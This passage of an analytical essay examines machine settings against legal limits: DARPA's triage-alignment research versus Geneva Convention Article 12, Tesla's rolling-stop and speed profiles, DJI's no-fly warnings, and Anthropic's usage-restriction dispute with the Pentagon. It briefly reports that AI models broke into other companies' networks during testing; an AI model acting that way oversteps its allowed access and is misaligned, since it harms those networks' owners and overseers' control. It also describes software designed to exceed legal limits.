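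Devitt lists nine kinds of content for a directive. One is the governance framework, including legal obligations, and the next is the commander's "goals, risk preferences, values and direction". Devitt expects these personal factors to change what the system may do. One commander might send a small drone close to the enemy, judging the pictures to be worth more than the drone, while another might hold it back.

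The list does not rank its items, and Devitt leaves the details to each state. But Devitt ties the commander's individual autonomy to what international humanitarian law provides for, which suggests that the law comes first. A directive for a machine would need to state this priority explicitly, so that the machine uses the commander's risk preferences only to rank actions the law allows.

Devitt also argues that commanders are morally responsible for a machine's actions only if they made a free decision, knew the relevant facts and were capable of making the judgement. Somebody who signed a directive after seeing selected information would not meet those conditions, and neither would a commander whose role had shrunk to ticking a box. This is a good argument for giving commanders real choices when an army wants to hold them responsible.

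Responsibility is a weaker argument for giving those choices to the lowest-ranking person involved. Devitt suggests that a higher commander should understand the directive of every autonomous system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. If responsibility brings a right to choose, the brigade commander has at least as strong a claim to the dial as the sergeant. The law also limits how personal the choice can be. Devitt describes proportionality as something each commander must assess individually, but notes that international courts judge the result by what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. Two reasonable commanders may reach different answers, and personal values can affect a decision within that range, but they don't excuse a decision outside it.

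The medical comparison has problems, some of which Devitt acknowledges. There is a lot of evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways nobody discussed beforehand. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions, and that it will keep to the agreement. But keeping to the agreement is a disadvantage if the commander would have changed their mind about it.

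Another difference is that a care directive follows the patient's values because it covers treatment of the patient's own body, while a commander's directive determines what happens to other people. Devitt answers the objection that commanders aren't in physical danger themselves by saying that they still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the psychological damage of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These risks might persuade commanders to take the process seriously, but they don't explain why a commander's attitude to risk, rather than the army's, should determine how much danger other people face.

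### DARPA's In the Moment programme

The most direct test of personal settings comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In a call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA sought software that could make decisions without human supervision in "difficult" domains, which it defined as those where trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists. Its main example was battlefield triage, in which medics decide which casualties to treat first.

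DARPA contrasted this with self-driving cars, whose developers choose risk values in advance and separately from the people who will use the cars. In the Moment would instead fit the software to individuals. The programme also needed a new measure of success, since researchers can't count errors when there are no right answers. Turek (2024), who managed the programme at the time of the 2022 call, explained in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* that it defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

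*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the software. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios in which each answer reflected a high or low level of an attribute, such as risk aversion or fairness. The researchers told language models what the attribute meant and asked them to decide like somebody with a high or low level of it. Without those instructions, the best model gave the "low" answer 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. The instructions raised this to 76.1%, and sampling several answers and combining them raised it further to 86.4%.

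The contractor Kitware later split the task in two, as its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and the software then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target profile. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 for favouring blameless patients. If treating a wounded attacker first rates 0.1 and treating the victim first rates 0.9, the distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so the software picks treating the victim first.

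By the time the programme tested the software on military medics, it was using four attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define them as follows:

- **Merit focus** is how far somebody prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far they prioritise patients by closeness to their own military unit.
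- **Personal safety** is how far they put their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay** is how far they prefer looking for more casualties to treating the ones they already have.

The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and analysed results from 64. Most of those recruited were combat medics, and the others included nurses, emergency medical technicians and physician assistants. The researchers used each participant's answers to triage questions to score them on the attributes, then chose one AI profile that closely matched those scores and another that matched poorly.

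Participants then saw the decisions of an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and a baseline AI with no target profile, and rated how much they trusted each one. They also chose which AI they would rather delegate to.

### How much the medics trusted it

Medics tended to trust an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but this similarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

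The results look much more impressive when participants had to choose between systems. McVay and colleagues report that they chose the aligned AI over the baseline 85% of the time. The two results are compatible, because someone who trusts one system only slightly more will still pick it every time they have to choose. The 85% also matches the programme's goal for its second phase, which was to raise that preference from 60% to 85%. In January 2026, Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* described the goal as increasing the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. That would be a much bigger achievement, because a medic who prefers one AI to another might still not want to delegate decisions about a patient to either.

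A pilot study with civilians found a similar effect. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 people with no medical training through Reddit and Amazon's online task marketplace. Participants made triage decisions, then rated their trust in imaginary decision-makers who had made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. They were more likely to give higher trust ratings to decision-makers who had made the same choice (odds ratio 1.87). The correlation between agreement and trust was about 0.15 in the Reddit group and 0.22 in the Amazon group.

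The pilot also tested whether people trusted a decision-maker more when they could see an explanation. Smith and colleagues count this hypothesis as supported, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). They measured alignment by whether the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant, so people may have been rewarding agreement.

The medics' study also built a profile of each medic. In a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, these profiles predicted the order in which medics treated casualties and whom they evacuated, which suggests that the attributes describe something fairly stable about a medic. Together, the studies support the premise that people prefer to delegate to a system that decides as they would, although the effect on trust is small and no lives were at stake.

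### The UK trials of October 2025

British researchers repeated much of this design with their own medics. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The researchers first profiled the medics using their decisions in desktop scenarios. The medics then worked through mass-casualty scenes in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities either matched or opposed their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI.

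Hiding the AI keeps people's general feelings about machines from affecting their answers, which isolates the effect of shared priorities. But an army couldn't hide the AI from medics who used it. Smith and colleagues review earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether people would rather have a human or a machine make such decisions, so the effect of revealing the AI is hard to predict.

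The British list of attributes also differs. It keeps merit focus and affiliation focus, but the other two are a patient's potential quality of life and life expectancy. Dstl gave no results in its announcement, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that analysis was continuing, so the trials don't yet add evidence for or against the American findings.

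### Article 12 and the order of treatment

International law appears to provide a right answer for some of the triage decisions that *In the Moment* assumes have none. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick members of armed forces and certain people who accompany them. Article 12 states that "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It also forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria.

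The wording leaves little room for exceptions. When an army has to abandon wounded people to the enemy, the same article requires it to leave medical staff behind only "as far as military considerations permit". The sentence about the order of treatment has no such qualification. Patients can't waive the protection either, under Article 7 of the Convention, which bars them from giving up any of their rights under it.

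Neither McVay and colleagues nor Dstl discusses Article 12. The comparison below is an inference from the treaty's text, and a military lawyer might read parts of that text differently.

Affiliation focus appears to conflict with the article, because belonging to the medic's unit is not a medical reason for priority. The conflict is clearest when the other patient is an enemy soldier, since favouring one's own unit then also means favouring one's own nationality. When both patients are on the same side, the list of forbidden distinctions is less clearly relevant, but the sentence about priority still applies. The British trials covered patients with comparable injuries, which makes the setting a tie-breaker. That is easier to defend, because somebody has to go first. But affiliation is still a non-medical reason, and an army could break ties by treating the nearest patient first instead.

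Merit focus seems even harder to defend. The British example was whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first. On a battlefield, the attacker will often be an enemy soldier, who is entitled to the same care as anyone else.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the programme's demonstrations of such a setting, in which a car injures a thief and a man who tried to stop him. The baseline AI treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious. When set to favour people with more moral merit, it treats the other man first. Article 12 would not apply to this scenario because it is civilian. But if the thief were a wounded enemy soldier and the other man the guard he had shot, the same setting would make the AI put blame ahead of medical need.

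The choice between searching for more wounded and staying with a patient is different because the law imposes duties on both sides. Article 15 requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures, without delay, to search for and collect the wounded. Article 12 requires them to care for the wounded in their power. Neither article settles whether a particular medic should finish a bandage or check the next ditch. A medic who checks the ditch has a medical reason, since someone there might be bleeding to death, though the ditch might also be empty. An operator could probably make this choice without breaking the Convention. However, it would be a problem if every medic's AI were set so strongly toward staying that the army searched for nobody.

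The Convention also seems to leave some room for preferences about personal safety, which concern the danger to the medic rather than the competing claims of patients. Article 15 requires all possible measures, and a medic who dies on the way to a casualty can't treat anyone. But Article 12 forbids wilfully leaving the wounded without care, so there must be a limit on how cautious a setting can be. Such a setting is also difficult to apply in practice because software has no body to protect. If the AI is directing other medics, it would be using one person's attitude to danger to decide how much danger somebody else must face.

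The earlier set of attributes raises the issue even more directly because it includes fairness, which Hu and colleagues define as treating people alike regardless of their group, identity or past actions. This is close to what Article 12 requires. Their software could aim for low fairness as readily as high, and for low "protocol focus", which means making more exceptions to the rules. This is reasonable for a research dataset, since people differ in these ways. In a fielded system, low settings for fairness and protocol focus would turn a legal duty and the institution's rules, respectively, into operator preferences.

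### What trust cannot show about lawfulness

DARPA planned for legal and ethical advice from the start. Under an early description of the programme (DARPA, 2022), one part would supply legal, moral and ethical expertise and help develop future Defense Department policy. In its call for proposals, DARPA also asked for "DevEthOps", the practice of checking the legal and ethical implications of design choices throughout development. DARPA (2023) announced the teams, with advisers from a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Researchers from both organisations joined the DARPA podcast episode *When should machines decide?* (2024).

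The advisers may well have raised Article 12, but McVay and colleagues don't mention any legal test of the four attributes in the results they presented. International attention has mostly been on other issues. *AI for Humanitarian Activities* (2026), an analysis from Harvard Law School's PILAC, observes that international discussion of AI in armed conflict has largely concerned weapons, targeting, cyber operations and battlefield decision support.

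The trust ratings can't fill this gap, because the experiment matches each aligned AI to its medic's own preferences. A medic who favours comrades receives an AI that also favours comrades, and will probably trust it. A medic who always treats the worst injury first receives an AI that does the same, and will probably trust that one. The 85% figure counts both equally as successes. If the baseline AI treats patients by medical need, as it did with the thief, then the first medic's preference for the aligned AI is a preference for breaking Article 12.

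A trusted AI could also make an unlawful preference more harmful. A medic biased towards comrades affects only the patients that medic can reach, but software with the same bias in its profile could apply it quickly and without supervision at every aid station in a brigade. The British researchers hope that more delegation will let medics triage larger groups. That could save many lives if the profile is lawful, but an unlawful one would push more enemy wounded to the back of the queue.

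Kitware's two-step method makes the problem fairly simple to fix. Before the arithmetic compares the options with the medic's profile, another check could discard any option that puts a less urgent patient ahead of a more urgent one for a non-medical reason. If an enemy soldier had a severed artery and a soldier from the medic's own unit had a broken arm, the check would remove the option of treating the arm first, and no setting for affiliation could restore it. Once the bleeding was under control, the medic's profile could still influence whether the AI recommended treating the arm next or looking for other casualties.

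The army's medical service would have to define medical urgency for the check, and doctors would argue about the definition. For example, a patient who is almost certain to die may be the most urgent case and also the one treatment helps least. The two new British attributes, life expectancy and quality of life, are disputable for a similar reason. Both are at least partly medical, but neither is obviously a reason for urgency.

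Researchers could then repeat the comparison with unlawful options removed for every AI, including the baseline. If medics still chose the aligned system about 85% of the time, its appeal would not depend on favouring comrades or punishing attackers, and an army could offer personal profiles with more confidence. If they chose it much less often, some of the original preference probably came from priorities the army isn't allowed to adopt.

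## User settings that let a machine exceed a legal limit

Researchers have so far tested the triage profiles only in experiments, but carmakers and drone makers already sell machines that let users exceed a legal limit. In October 2020, Tesla sent some customers a software update that let their cars roll through stop signs if the driver had chosen a setting that allowed it.

### Tesla's rolling stop

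The feature was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a test version of the software with which a Tesla steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the notice the company later filed with the US government, gives seven conditions for a rolling stop:

1. The driver had enabled the feature in the FSD profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction must stop.
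3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility on the approach was good enough.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The driver controlled only the first condition, by opting in to a mode that Tesla called "Assertive", as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla set the other six, which limited fairly narrowly when the preference applied. But the feature appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop, even at an empty crossroads. Under the narrowing rule, opting in would have had no effect. Tesla instead replaced the legal requirement with its own looser rule and let the driver switch it on.

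Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues". He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear, with no cars or pedestrians. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the feature.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, pointed out that federal law bans the sale of vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk. Such defects include "intentional design choices that are unsafe", so a feature could be defective even if it worked as Tesla intended. In its recall letter, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), the agency stated that failing to stop at a stop sign can make a crash more likely. NHTSA therefore acted because of the danger, and did not treat the breach of state law as a defect in itself.

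Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided the next day to recall 53,822 vehicles. A software update in February would disable the feature without a visit to a garage. Tesla's page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, described the recall as proactive, though NHTSA had already been asking questions. Because Tesla agreed to the recall, no court had to decide whether the feature was a defect.

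The absence of known crashes is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only a few thousand cars had FSD Beta at the end of September 2021 and nearly 60,000 had it in January, so most of them had had the software for less than four months. Tesla did not report how many of their drivers had opted in. The fourth and fifth conditions also depend on what the car detects. If it missed a cyclist, it would treat the intersection as clear and roll into it at up to 2.5 metres per second. A full stop would give the car and the cyclist a little more time. Musk may well have been right about most crossings, but his defence depends on the cameras detecting everyone.

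### Mad Max and the later speed profiles

The recall removed the rolling stop but left the driving profiles in place. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that in the United States, FSD can exceed posted speed limits and offers modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla describes Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, as quoted in Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*.

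American drivers could once set their own margin relative to the speed limit. Version 14 of FSD replaced that setting with the fixed profiles, so the driver now picks a driving style and Tesla decides how fast the car goes in each style. Owners have asked for the old control back. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has refused and called it an "anti-pattern", an engineer's term for a common but bad design (凤凰网, *特斯拉超速被交警拦下开罚单 司机坚称自己无辜*, 2026). This seems to get the narrowing rule backwards, because drivers can still choose Mad Max to break the limit but have lost a direct way to keep the car strictly at it.

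According to the same account, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a driver for going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver insisted that FSD had been driving. The police answered that driver assistance does not replace the driver, who remains legally responsible. The account does not identify the profile in use, so the speed can't be attributed to the Mad Max profile.

NHTSA has taken much the same position as the Parker police. When it asked Tesla for information about Mad Max in October 2025, it said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). No outcome of that inquiry is publicly known.

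The same month, NHTSA opened a larger investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.88 million Teslas and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most reports described cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. NHTSA again started from the premise that the driver is fully responsible, but it also wanted to know whether FSD made some moves so unexpectedly that the driver had no chance to intervene.

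That question mostly doesn't apply to speed profiles, since a driver who selects Mad Max should expect the car to go fast. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) described the suspected defect to Tesla. It listed violations at red lights and railway crossings, wrong-way driving and misuse of lanes, but not speeding.

The investigation has moved slowly. In January 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand for traffic violations, at about 300 a day, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended its deadline for several answers to 23 February. In March Electrek reported that the investigation was still open, along with two other federal inquiries into FSD. As of early December 2026, it has produced no known finding.

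NHTSA's newest file concerns alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis, which may have no driver to hold responsible. On 9 October 2026, the regulator began evaluating a petition described in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026). The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, none of them a crash, and the petitioner's evidence was three video links. It is not yet a defect investigation. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calculated that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

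According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), some of these robotaxis are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. A passenger in one cannot brake for a school crossing. If the allegation is true, Tesla is responsible for the speeding, and the Parker police's answer would not work.

### Speed offsets in Europe

Tesla's European customers get two settings instead of the named profiles: "Speed Offset", which lets the driver set a margin above the legal limit, and "Contextual Max Speed", which adjusts to the flow of traffic. With an offset of 10 km/h, a car on a street with a 30 km/h limit may drive itself at 40 km/h.

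The Swedish Transport Administration wrote in April 2026 to the EU committee that was considering whether to approve FSD across the bloc. It said that letting automated systems systematically exceed speed limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation. It recommended voting against approval unless Tesla removed the function. Approval needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

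Other countries had accepted the function because, they said, the driver remains in charge. Denmark's road authority knew when it provisionally approved the system that drivers could set it above the speed limit, according to B.T.'s *Færdselsstyrelsen efter svensk Tesla-skepsis* (2026). The authority said that FSD is driver assistance and that the driver is always fully responsible, including for speed. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was still a concern, but gave the same reason for approving the system.

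Both sides can be right about the law and still disagree about the design. Denmark addressed whom a court should punish after the car speeds, while Sweden was asking whether a regulator should approve a control whose purpose is to make the car speed. With a supervised system, a regulator can hold the driver responsible and also require the manufacturer to remove the offset.

Removing the offset would not prevent all speeding. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* that a Belgian road-safety group tested FSD around Brussels and found that it exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested. The group also found that the system often misread speed limits. A car with no offset would still drive at 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone if it misread the limit as 50.

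### What the field data leave out

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often each profile breaks the law. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that federal crash reporting leaves out automated traffic violations that don't end in a crash (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). It also leaves out the miles driven. The 58 incidents in the federal investigation therefore can't be turned into a rate or compared with the rate for human drivers.

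To compare the profiles, researchers would need the miles driven in each, the time spent above the limit and how far the cars exceeded it. They would also have to account for differences between the drivers who choose each profile, because people who pick Mad Max probably drove faster than those who pick Sloth before either had the software. NHTSA has at least asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD engaged.

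Individual crashes don't supply the missing evidence. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that a Model 3 with driver assistance engaged killed 82-year-old Stephen Field in Buena Vista, New Jersey. Nothing published connects the crash to a profile, despite its resemblance to the rolling stop. The car may have failed to detect the sign.

### DJI's no-fly zones become warnings

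In contrast to Tesla's recall, the Chinese company DJI gave users more control. Its apps used to stop drones from flying into restricted areas such as airports, power plants, emergency zones and the airspace over the White House (heise, *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*). On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings, after a similar change in Europe in 2024. DJI (2025) said the app would now show official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and mark the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones". The pilot sees the warning and decides whether to fly on.

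Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports two reasons DJI gave for removing its blocks. Regulators already hold the operator ultimately responsible, and authorities can now use Remote ID, a system through which drones broadcast their identity and position, to find and punish pilots who break the rules. DJI had introduced its blocks before Remote ID existed.

By DJI's own account, the airport zones it blocked also did not always match the FAA's boundaries, because it had drawn them from an international standard. A block based on an inaccurate map stops lawful flights and may miss unlawful ones. Even an accurate map doesn't show who has permission to fly, such as a power company inspecting its own plant.

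The case for the change is weaker where harm comes quickly. Remote ID may help police find a pilot after a drone has forced a firefighting aircraft to turn back, but by then the fire has spread. Remote ID also deters only pilots who know the rules and care about being caught, whereas the old block stopped careless beginners too. It is unclear whether violations rose after January 2025. A fair comparison would have to separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of Remote ID and any growth in the number of drones.

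### Speed assistance that drivers can override

EU law requires ordinary cars to respond to speeding but not to prevent it. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which finds the current limit from road signs, maps or both. When the driver exceeds the limit, the car must sound or vibrate a warning, push the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot, or gently reduce its speed.

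The same law protects the driver's ability to go faster. A driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off until the next time the car starts. This limits the damage a wrong reading can do. If the car mistakes a 30 sign on a side road for the limit on the main road, the driver can override it by pressing harder.

A speed offset may produce the same speed on the same street as pressing the pedal, but it is a standing instruction that the driver may have set weeks earlier on an empty motorway and forgotten by the time the car reaches a school. A driver who presses the pedal has just felt or heard the warning and is making a decision about the current road. With an offset, the driver can still brake, but has to notice first that the car is going too fast.

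The table sorts the designs by who enforces the limit.

| Design | What the machine does at the limit | How the user can pass it | Who enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI app before the change | Blocks the flight | Not by ignoring a warning | The machine |
| Tesla at all-way stops after the recall | Stops completely, if it sees the sign | By taking over the driving | The machine |
| EU speed assistance that slows the car | Reduces speed | By pressing the pedal or switching it off for the trip | The machine, until the user objects |
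| EU speed assistance that only warns | Beeps or vibrates | By carrying on | The user, with a reminder |
| DJI app after the change | Shows a warning | By flying on | The user, with a reminder |
| Tesla speed offset or fast profile | Drives past the limit | By choosing the setting once | The user, by supervising |

The last row is the hardest to defend because, with an offset, the software itself breaks the limit, and the user who authorized this is also supposed to stop it. In the other cases, a DJI pilot who ignores a warning usually steers the drone into the zone personally, and a driver who ignores a beep keeps pressing the accelerator.

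Hard blocks work only if the machine has accurate data on the law and its exceptions. They suit limits that are easy to map and that few people have permission to cross, such as the restriction on flying over the White House. Speed limits are harder to track because they change with roadworks and school hours, and signs may be badly placed. A speed limiter that the driver can override with the accelerator is therefore a sensible compromise.

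### Human practice versus the letter of the law

Musk's defence of the rolling stop suggests a broader argument that a machine should drive as careful people do rather than exactly as the law requires. Many human drivers roll through empty intersections and go a little over the limit, and police overlook much of it.

There are some good reasons for a car to copy human drivers who break traffic laws. A car that sticks to 50 while everybody else does 60 makes others brake or overtake, so keeping up with them may be safer. Owners may also switch off self-driving software that annoys them, much as people might refuse cars with a compulsory ethics setting. If the software drives better than they do, its strictness could lead to more deaths. A law may also exist for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. For example, a full stop gives a person time to look both ways, but a car with cameras on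 every side can see in all directions at once.

The second reason needs evidence that the software is safer, and Tesla's public figures are poor evidence. The senators' letter says that the company compared Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed with a broader federal category, tow-away crashes. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older. And it counted a crash against FSD only if the system had been on within five seconds before impact, while federal reporting uses 30 seconds.

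Keeping up with traffic can justify going 5 mph over the limit when the surrounding cars do, but it can't justify a profile that is faster than the traffic, and it doesn't apply on an empty street. It also doesn't justify the rolling stop, which required that no relevant moving cars be nearby. The Parker driver was 42% over the limit. Compared with driving at 45 mph, that speed about doubles the braking distance and saves roughly four minutes over ten miles.

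Software that copies human drivers' speeding also helps to preserve it. Suppose that the limit is 50 and human drivers average 55. If 40% of cars switch to software that matches the traffic, the average stays at 55. If the software keeps to the limit instead, the average falls to 53 even if no human driver slows down, and it will fall further because some drivers stuck behind a law-abiding car will have to. Sweden expects some of automation's safety benefit to come from this effect. The change would be awkward at first, when a few slow cars are mixed in with many fast ones, and matching the traffic makes most sense during that period.

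Police tolerance of minor speeding is a poor guide for software. An officer who excuses a driver for going 5 over the limit is judging one driver on one road, and can be stricter near a school. A manufacturer that writes the same tolerance into a profile applies it wherever the software runs, unless engineers have programmed exceptions. This is closer to changing the speed limit, which is the legislature's job.

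Legislatures can relax a rule when practice shows that it is too strict. Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982, and other US states have followed. Tesla could have asked a state to permit slow rolling stops under its seven conditions and supported the request with test data. The state could then have set the speed, required proof that the cars detect cyclists, and withdrawn permission if problems arose.

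For stop signs and speed limits, following the law exactly seems the better default, with the driver able to override it momentarily if the car allows. This default is less convincing when obeying the law is dangerous or impossible, such as when a fallen tree blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go round, but a car that treats every traffic rule as absolute would stay stopped until the tree was moved.

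## Supplier limits on lawful military use

Unlike Tesla, whose driving profiles let cars do more than the law allowed, Anthropic set limits that could be stricter than the law. The company, which makes the language model Claude, got into a dispute with the US military because its contracts barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law and the Pentagon might both allow them.

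A supplier's limit could remove the one action that a lawful order requires, even though the limit looks harmless under the narrowing rule because it only removes actions from the allowed set *C*. The supplier is a private company outside the chain of command, which raises the question of whether it should have that power.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest public history of what followed in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two restrictions applied from the start, and for about two years the Pentagon did not treat them as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

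That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats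 conflicted, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

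### The Pentagon's argument

Put as a chain of premises, the Pentagon's position is roughly this:

1. The law already limits what the military may do, and "all lawful uses" leaves those limits in place.
2. Within the law, elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, because the public can hold them to account.
3. A supplier that enforces its own limits could make a system stop in the middle of an operation.
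4. The military should therefore not depend on a supplier that insists on them.

The first premise is true, because a Pentagon free to use Claude for anything lawful would still have to follow its own rules, including the ROE and Directive 3000.09. But the Pentagon can rewrite those rules by itself, and it was due to revise the directive that year. A supplier that gave up its contract terms because of the directive would be relying on a policy its customer could change.

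Hegseth stated the second premise when he said that the President and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces. That seems right in principle, since Anthropic's executives answer to no voter and are free to loosen the policy they wrote. It is less clear how much accountability the government offers in practice. The Brennan Center for Justice points out that Congress and the public often cannot see whether military AI complies with the laws of war. It adds that the Pentagon itself may lack the data to check, because suppliers treat their systems as proprietary.

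Michael based the third premise partly on an incident involving the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record describe Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

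Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Lin found no other evidence that the company wanted a role in approving operations. If Michael's account is accurate, though, the offer was a bad one, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company executive to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the Pentagon's side, arguing that when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on, commanders can't be certain what the system will do.

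### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic had a separate reason for each restriction. On weapons, it argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise.

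Testing can settle a claim about a model's reliability, at least for one model and one task at a time. The supplier knows things about its model that the customer doesn't, but the Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each version of Claude before they approve it, and they know more than Anthropic about the conditions it would face. Reliability also changes with every new model, so a restriction based on reliability should state what test result would lift it, such as an error rate in identifying targets that is below a set limit.

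The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. This supports Anthropic's claim because it is a good reason to keep such models away from weapons. It is also embarrassing because, as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued, it gives reason to doubt that these companies should design the guardrails.

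The argument against mass surveillance applies however well the model works, and more reliable models would make the problem worse. Anthropic regards mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights, and Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, if an agency may lawfully read anyone's public posts, human analysts could follow a few hundred people, but a model could read everything that everyone in a city has posted and compile a file on each of them, without any single step being unlawful.

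If the law has such a gap, the obvious remedy is for Congress to close it. A company's contract is a poor substitute because it binds only one supplier and one customer. But Congress can take years to act, and a company that thinks a use is wrong has to decide now whether to sell its product for that use.

Anthropic's remaining premise is that a supplier may decline to sell for a particular use and the customer may go elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. This premise seems the strongest part of the company's case, because the company claimed no right to keep the contract and its refusal to sell doesn't stop anyone else from selling.

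### A clause, a trained refusal and a power to withdraw

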